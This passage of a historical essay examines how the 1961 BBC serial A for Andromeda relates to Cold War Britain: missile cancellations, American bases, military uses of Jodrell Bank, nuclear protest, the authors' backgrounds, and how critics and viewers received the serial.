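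The production dates rule out some early-1960s fears as influences on the serial. The BBC made Hoyle an offer for his story in late June 1960. Elliot's scripts came in the spring of 1961, and the cast recorded the episodes between 1 August and 13 September. The mock interviews with Reinhart followed on 22 September.

| Date | Event | Progress of the serial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 April 1960 | Britain cancels its Blue Streak missile as a weapon | Before the BBC's offer to Hoyle |
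| 1 November 1960 | Britain announces an American submarine base at Holy Loch | After Hoyle's outline, before Elliot's scripts |
| 17 January 1961 | President Eisenhower's farewell address | Before Elliot delivers any scripts |
| 12 April 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbits the Earth | Elliot is delivering scripts |
| 13 August 1961 | East Germany starts building the Berlin Wall | During studio recording |
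| 30 October 1961 | Soviet test of a 50-megaton bomb | The day before the fifth episode |

Elliot could have had Holy Loch or Eisenhower's speech in mind, but Hoyle couldn't have when he first told the BBC his plot.

### Dependence on the United States

Blue Streak was meant to be Britain's own long-range ballistic missile. According to Hansard (1960), the record of parliamentary debates, the Minister of Defence, Harold Watkinson, told the Commons that the government had spent about £65 million on it and that completing it would cost between £500 million and £600 million. He justified stopping on military grounds, saying that an enemy could too easily destroy a missile that had to be launched from a fixed site. He hoped instead to buy Skybolt, an American missile still in development that British bombers would carry. The two governments agreed on Skybolt later in 1960, but the United States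 cancelled it at the end of 1962.

One Conservative MP, Farey-Jones, said the decision to cancel Blue Streak would put British space research "in pawn to the United States" for 25 to 50 years. Watkinson himself conceded that Britain could at that point reach space only if the Americans launched its satellites, on American terms. But many MPs welcomed the cancellation. Labour's George Brown complained that it had come too late, and the Liberal leader, Jo Grimond, wanted Britain to give up its independent deterrent.

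In *A for Andromeda*, a British rocket base gets an advanced missile from a machine that no ally controls. For anyone who regretted the cancellation of the Blue Streak missile, this was a fantasy of getting it back, but the story undercuts the fantasy by making Britain depend on the machine. The parallel is close, and the cancellation was recent news when Hoyle sold his outline, but neither author is known to have mentioned it as a source.

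Holy Loch, on the west coast of Scotland, is the nearest real counterpart to Vandenberg's position at Thorness. In November 1960 the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, announced that American submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles would be based there. The Herald reports that he had private misgivings about putting a "major nuclear target" so close to Glasgow. On 13 December, according to Hansard, the Labour MP Woodrow Wyatt pressed him on whether the submarines could be used without consulting Britain. Macmillan said he was satisfied that he and the American President understood each other completely. The next day, also according to Hansard, Watkinson told another MP that the missiles were "under the control of the United States Government".

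Elliot wrote his scripts soon after this, so a Scottish base with an American general monitoring the work would have seemed topical. A simpler explanation for the setting, though, is Hoyle's love of hillwalking, which Oikofuge's *Fred Hoyle* describes as one of his great passions. He also sent the characters of a later novel walking in the Highlands. A remote coast also suits a secret project, whoever is in charge of it.

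In *British Science Fiction and the Cold War, 1945-1969*, Daley (2013) describes a Britain that relied on American military support and was a likely target for Soviet attack. The break-up of its empire added to worries about its rank. Nicoll similarly describes the Britain of the novel as a former imperial power reduced to "also-ran status". Daley's thesis has sections on the BBC's successful Quatermass science fiction serials of the 1950s and the 1961 film *The Day the Earth Caught Fire*, but none on *A for Andromeda*, perhaps partly because most of its episodes are lost.

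### Science under military control

Britain's radio telescope at Jodrell Bank in Cheshire was already famous and had played a part in the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, it was the only telescope in the world that could detect the rocket that carried the satellite. UoM History's *Hidden Cold War history at Jodrell Bank Observatory* (2017) says this silenced the critics of the observatory's director, Bernard Lovell, and brought in money from the British and American governments. The public knew about the episode, and Hoyle, as an astronomer, almost certainly did too.

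The telescope also secretly monitored Soviet missiles in the 1960s. Only Lovell and two other employees knew about this, according to David Abrutat, the official historian of the intelligence agency GCHQ, cited in BBC News' *How Jodrell Bank spied on Soviet missile launches*. According to Jodrell Bank's own history, the telescope served as Britain's early-warning system in the early 1960s, and air force teams stood ready to take control of it during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

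Hoyle and Elliot are unlikely to have known any of this. If Vineyard is right that the telescope in the serial was meant to intercept enemy radio traffic, they guessed well. The guess wasn't difficult after Sputnik, especially for Hoyle, who had worked on naval radar during the war. They also weren't copying Jodrell Bank in detail. *A for Andromda* [sic], a web page about the period, points out that the telescope in the novel sounds more like the one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, a fixed dish that opened in 1963.

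The real telescope's history also makes it harder to see the armed forces as simply taking over science. Building it had left Lovell badly in debt, so he looked for military uses for it in the hope of getting defence money, with limited success. Government files suggest that he was keener to offer it for surveillance than officials were to use it. Fleming probably did much the same when he first pressed for the machine. Both men wanted something too expensive for a university and went to the state for it.

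People mostly remember Eisenhower's farewell address for its warning about the "military-industrial complex", the combined influence of the armed forces and the arms industry. He also said that research had become so costly that a government contract was "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity", and that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". The remark about contracts fits Reinhart's project well, since he depends on ministers for everything. The warning about the arms industry fits less well, because Intel buys a medicine from the government rather than selling it weapons. Eisenhower was also talking about the United States, and there is no sign that Elliot used the speech.

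C. P. Snow, a novelist and former government scientist, gave a British version of the worry in lectures at Harvard in 1960, published the next year as *Science and Government*. He described how two scientific advisers, Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann, had clashed over radar and the bombing of Germany. He argued that a handful of people were making the most important choices in secret, and that those with the legal authority to choose often couldn't judge the science. MPs had faced the same problem over the Blue Streak missile. One MP, Chetwynd, said the government had both started and stopped it on "the best military and technical advice", and asked who these advisers were. Watkinson replied that Chetwynd should pay more attention to defence debates.

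The Minister who questions Fleming in the novel cannot check what Fleming tells him, which is the position Snow described. Snow's answer was to bring more scientists into government, but *A for Andromeda* gives little reason to think this would help. Geers is called "Doctor" and Dawnay is a distinguished scientist, yet both want the machine to keep running, at least at first.

### Nuclear dread

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in 1958. In February 1961 a more militant group, the Committee of 100, held its first demonstration outside the Ministry of Defence in London. It was protesting against the arrival at Holy Loch of the *Proteus*, the American supply ship for the Polaris submarines. According to CND's *Musicians and demonstrators in Holy Loch, Scotland protesting against Polaris missiles, 1961*, about 4,000 people sat down. Elliot delivered his first scripts the following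 month.

Others took the opposite view. The Spectator's *Showing the Flag* (1961) said that the crowds at Holy Loch could have shown "greater sense" by cheering the *Proteus*, because submarines that could survive a first strike made war less likely. Some residents were also hostile to the protesters. The night before the ship arrived, a dozen young local men beached the protesters' dinghies and kayaks.

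British films had been dealing with the bomb for a decade. Grant argues in *Images of Survival, Stories of Destruction* that they changed most in 1954, with news of the hydrogen bomb. Earlier films tended to treat atomic attack as something the country could survive, like the Blitz, while later ones showed the end of everything. Grant's example from the earlier period is *Seven Days to Noon* (1950), in which Professor Willingdon, a scientist at a secret government research station, steals a bomb and threatens to destroy the centre of London unless the Prime Minister gives up such weapons. The film treats him with some sympathy but sides firmly with the authorities.

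Like Willingdon, Fleming is a government scientist who turns against his own work and acts alone, but this story, eleven years later, sides with the scientist. CND alone may not explain the change, because Fleming threatens a machine rather than a city, which makes him much easier to support than Willingdon. The two stories also involve different weapons, since Willingdon wants Britain to get rid of the bomb, while Fleming objects to the machine.

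There is no nuclear war in *A for Andromeda*. Britain answers the foreign missiles with a better one, and none of the summaries mentions anyone proposing disarmament. *The Spectator* could have approved of that part of the plot. Viewers learned of the senders' concern about nuclear war only in the sequel, in the summer of 1962.

The Soviet Union exploded its 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested, between the fourth and fifth episodes. The serial was already complete, so the test can't have influenced it, but it may have made the orbiting missiles in the sixth episode, broadcast eight days later, more frightening to some viewers. The missiles were probably inspired by Sputnik, which had shown that Soviet rockets could reach any country, and perhaps by Gagarin's flight if Elliot was still revising the script.

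*A for Andromda* offers the best Cold War reading, in which the machine gains influence by "pandering to the military and economic fears and hopes of the British". On this reading, Elliot didn't need to take a side on the bomb. The missiles matter because they frighten ministers into accepting help without asking many questions about where it comes from.

### What Hoyle and Elliot brought to it

Hoyle had set scientists against politicians before. In *The Black Cloud*, an intelligent cloud of gas settles around the Sun and cuts off its light. Black Gate's *A Scientist's Science Fiction Novel* quotes the book's hero, the Cambridge astronomer Chris Kingsley, complaining of a social order with politicians at the top, the military next and "the real brains at the bottom". Kingsley agrees to work at a government research station only if no officials are allowed inside. Oikofuge finds the same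 idea throughout Hoyle's fiction, that politicians are too stupid for the scientific age and scientists should take over. Hoyle warned in his preface that linking a character's opinions to the author's "may be unwarranted", but Oikofuge thinks the word "may" excuses him too easily.

The politicians in *The Black Cloud* assume that any alien intelligence must be evil. The Americans and the Soviets fire hydrogen bombs at the Cloud, the scientists warn it, and it sends the rockets back, destroying three cities. In *A for Andromeda*, the government trusts the alien machine and a scientist suspects it. Politicians misjudge the alien intelligence in both stories, by being too hostile in the first and too trusting in the second, which suggests that Hoyle had a low opinion of them.

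*The Black Cloud* also resembles the Thorness story in a smaller way. Two scientists, one of them Kingsley, die while trying to absorb the Cloud's knowledge from a bank of screens, the first apparently in a trance. Christine's death at the terminals looks like a reworking of this, so her death may well have been in Hoyle's outline.

Elliot, by contrast, trained after the war with a documentary company whose sponsors included the government's Central Office of Information and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. In 1958 he made *The Golden Egg*, a dramatised documentary about big business. He later created *Mogul*, a BBC drama about the oil industry that began in 1965, and wrote 29 of its 136 episodes. In 1971 the Society of Film and Television Arts gave him its Shell International Award for the series.

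Elliot knew from his career how large companies worked and was apparently comfortable in them, so Intel is hard to read as an attack on business in general. His experience may do more to explain Azaran, the sequel's oil state. He had spent much of the war in the Middle East and had then worked for a film company whose sponsors included an oil company. He could have invented Azaran without either experience, but they would have helped.

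Oikofuge thinks Elliot was "not entirely on board" with Hoyle's belief in rule by scientists, citing the sequel's moral about science and scientists. The first story supports the claim at least as well. Bridger sells secrets, Dawnay ignores warnings because the experiment is so good, and the scientists agree only when it is almost too late. Fleming is right about the machine, but he never suggests that scientists should run it instead of ministers.

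Hoyle's contempt for politicians survives, at least in the novel, where Nicoll finds the same selfishness in every party. So *A for Andromeda* seems to keep Hoyle's low opinion of ministers but drop his high opinion of scientists. The doubts about scientists may not be Elliot's alone. Kingsley and his colleagues helped to get three cities destroyed, which suggests that Hoyle had some doubts too.

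### Politics or thriller?

Spy fiction may have influenced the portrayal of Intel more than politics did. Hoyle's earlier novel *Ossian's Ride* is also set in 1970 and is about a mysterious corporation that makes pharmaceuticals behind a fortified border in Ireland. Oikofuge suspects that the novel was partly a response to the James Bond books, because it has a shadowy organisation bent on world domination, an odd villain and an exotic henchman. Intel, Kaufmann and his armed chauffeur would fit the same description.

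However, Hoyle sympathises with the corporation in *Ossian's Ride*, so Intel isn't simply that corporation moved to Switzerland. The enzyme deal is also unusual for a thriller. A Bond villain steals what he wants or blackmails someone for it, while Kaufmann becomes a government's business partner. We can learn little about fears of corporate power in 1961 from Intel's spying and shooting, but Hoyle and Elliot's decision to have it make a deal with ministers is more revealing.

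The organisations that helped to make the serial don't seem to have taken it as an attack on them. In July 1961 the army let the BBC film its base at Manorbier in Wales as Thorness, and lent the helicopter and launch. The crew also filmed at IBM's London offices. The army may not have read the scripts closely, and its help doesn't show that it agreed with the plot. Still, it would probably have been less helpful if it had expected the serial to turn viewers against it. The BBC apparently had no difficulty with the serial either, but it judged *The War Game*, Peter Watkins's 1965 film about a nuclear attack on Britain, too horrifying to show and kept it off television until 1985.

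The BBC promoted *A for Andromeda* as science. The *Radio Times* called it a major television event because it had Hoyle's authority behind it. *The Times* thought it started well, and the *Evening News* called it "a jolly good successor to Quatermass". L. Marsland Gander of *The Daily Telegraph* felt impatient, and Philip Phillips of the *Daily Herald* said he wouldn't be watching the other six episodes. Critics who wrote after the opening episode couldn't have judged the missiles or the enzyme deal, so their silence about the politics means little.

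Viewers' comments are more useful because some were made after later episodes. The BBC's audience researchers reported on the first, fifth and seventh episodes, and many of the people they asked found the serial slow and too full of scientific terms. After the fifth episode, one viewer called it "spine-chilling" and another objected to the creation of Andromeda as "absolutely against Christian belief". In letters to the *Radio Times*, B. W. Wolfe of Basingstoke was captivated by Andromeda's beauty, and C. W. Bartlett of Watford told other readers that DNA really existed. None of these people mentioned the Americans, the missiles or Intel. These are only a handful of comments, and the full audience reports may contain other views, but they suggest that artificial life bothered viewers more than who owned the machine.

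The serial drew a large audience, with about 7.5 million people watching the first episode, 12.9 million the last, and 9.6 million on average. According to We Are Cult, the figure rose every week except one. Much of the increase probably came from viewers wanting to know what happened next, and evening audiences also tend to grow as the nights get longer. Some people had little choice, since one viewer in eight could receive only the BBC in 1960–61, according to Silvey's *Listening and Viewing in the Sixties*. The figures don't show whether people saw the serial as a warning about the government, or even whether they enjoyed it.

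In a BBC report on science fiction, staff members Donald Bull and Alice Frick concluded that more people had watched *A for Andromeda* than liked it. According to Doctor Who News' *An Unearthly Series*, they grouped it with *The Quatermass Experiment* as a story in which an alien presence threatens all of mankind. Bull was in a good position to say what the story was about, because he had attended the meeting where Hoyle first outlined it.
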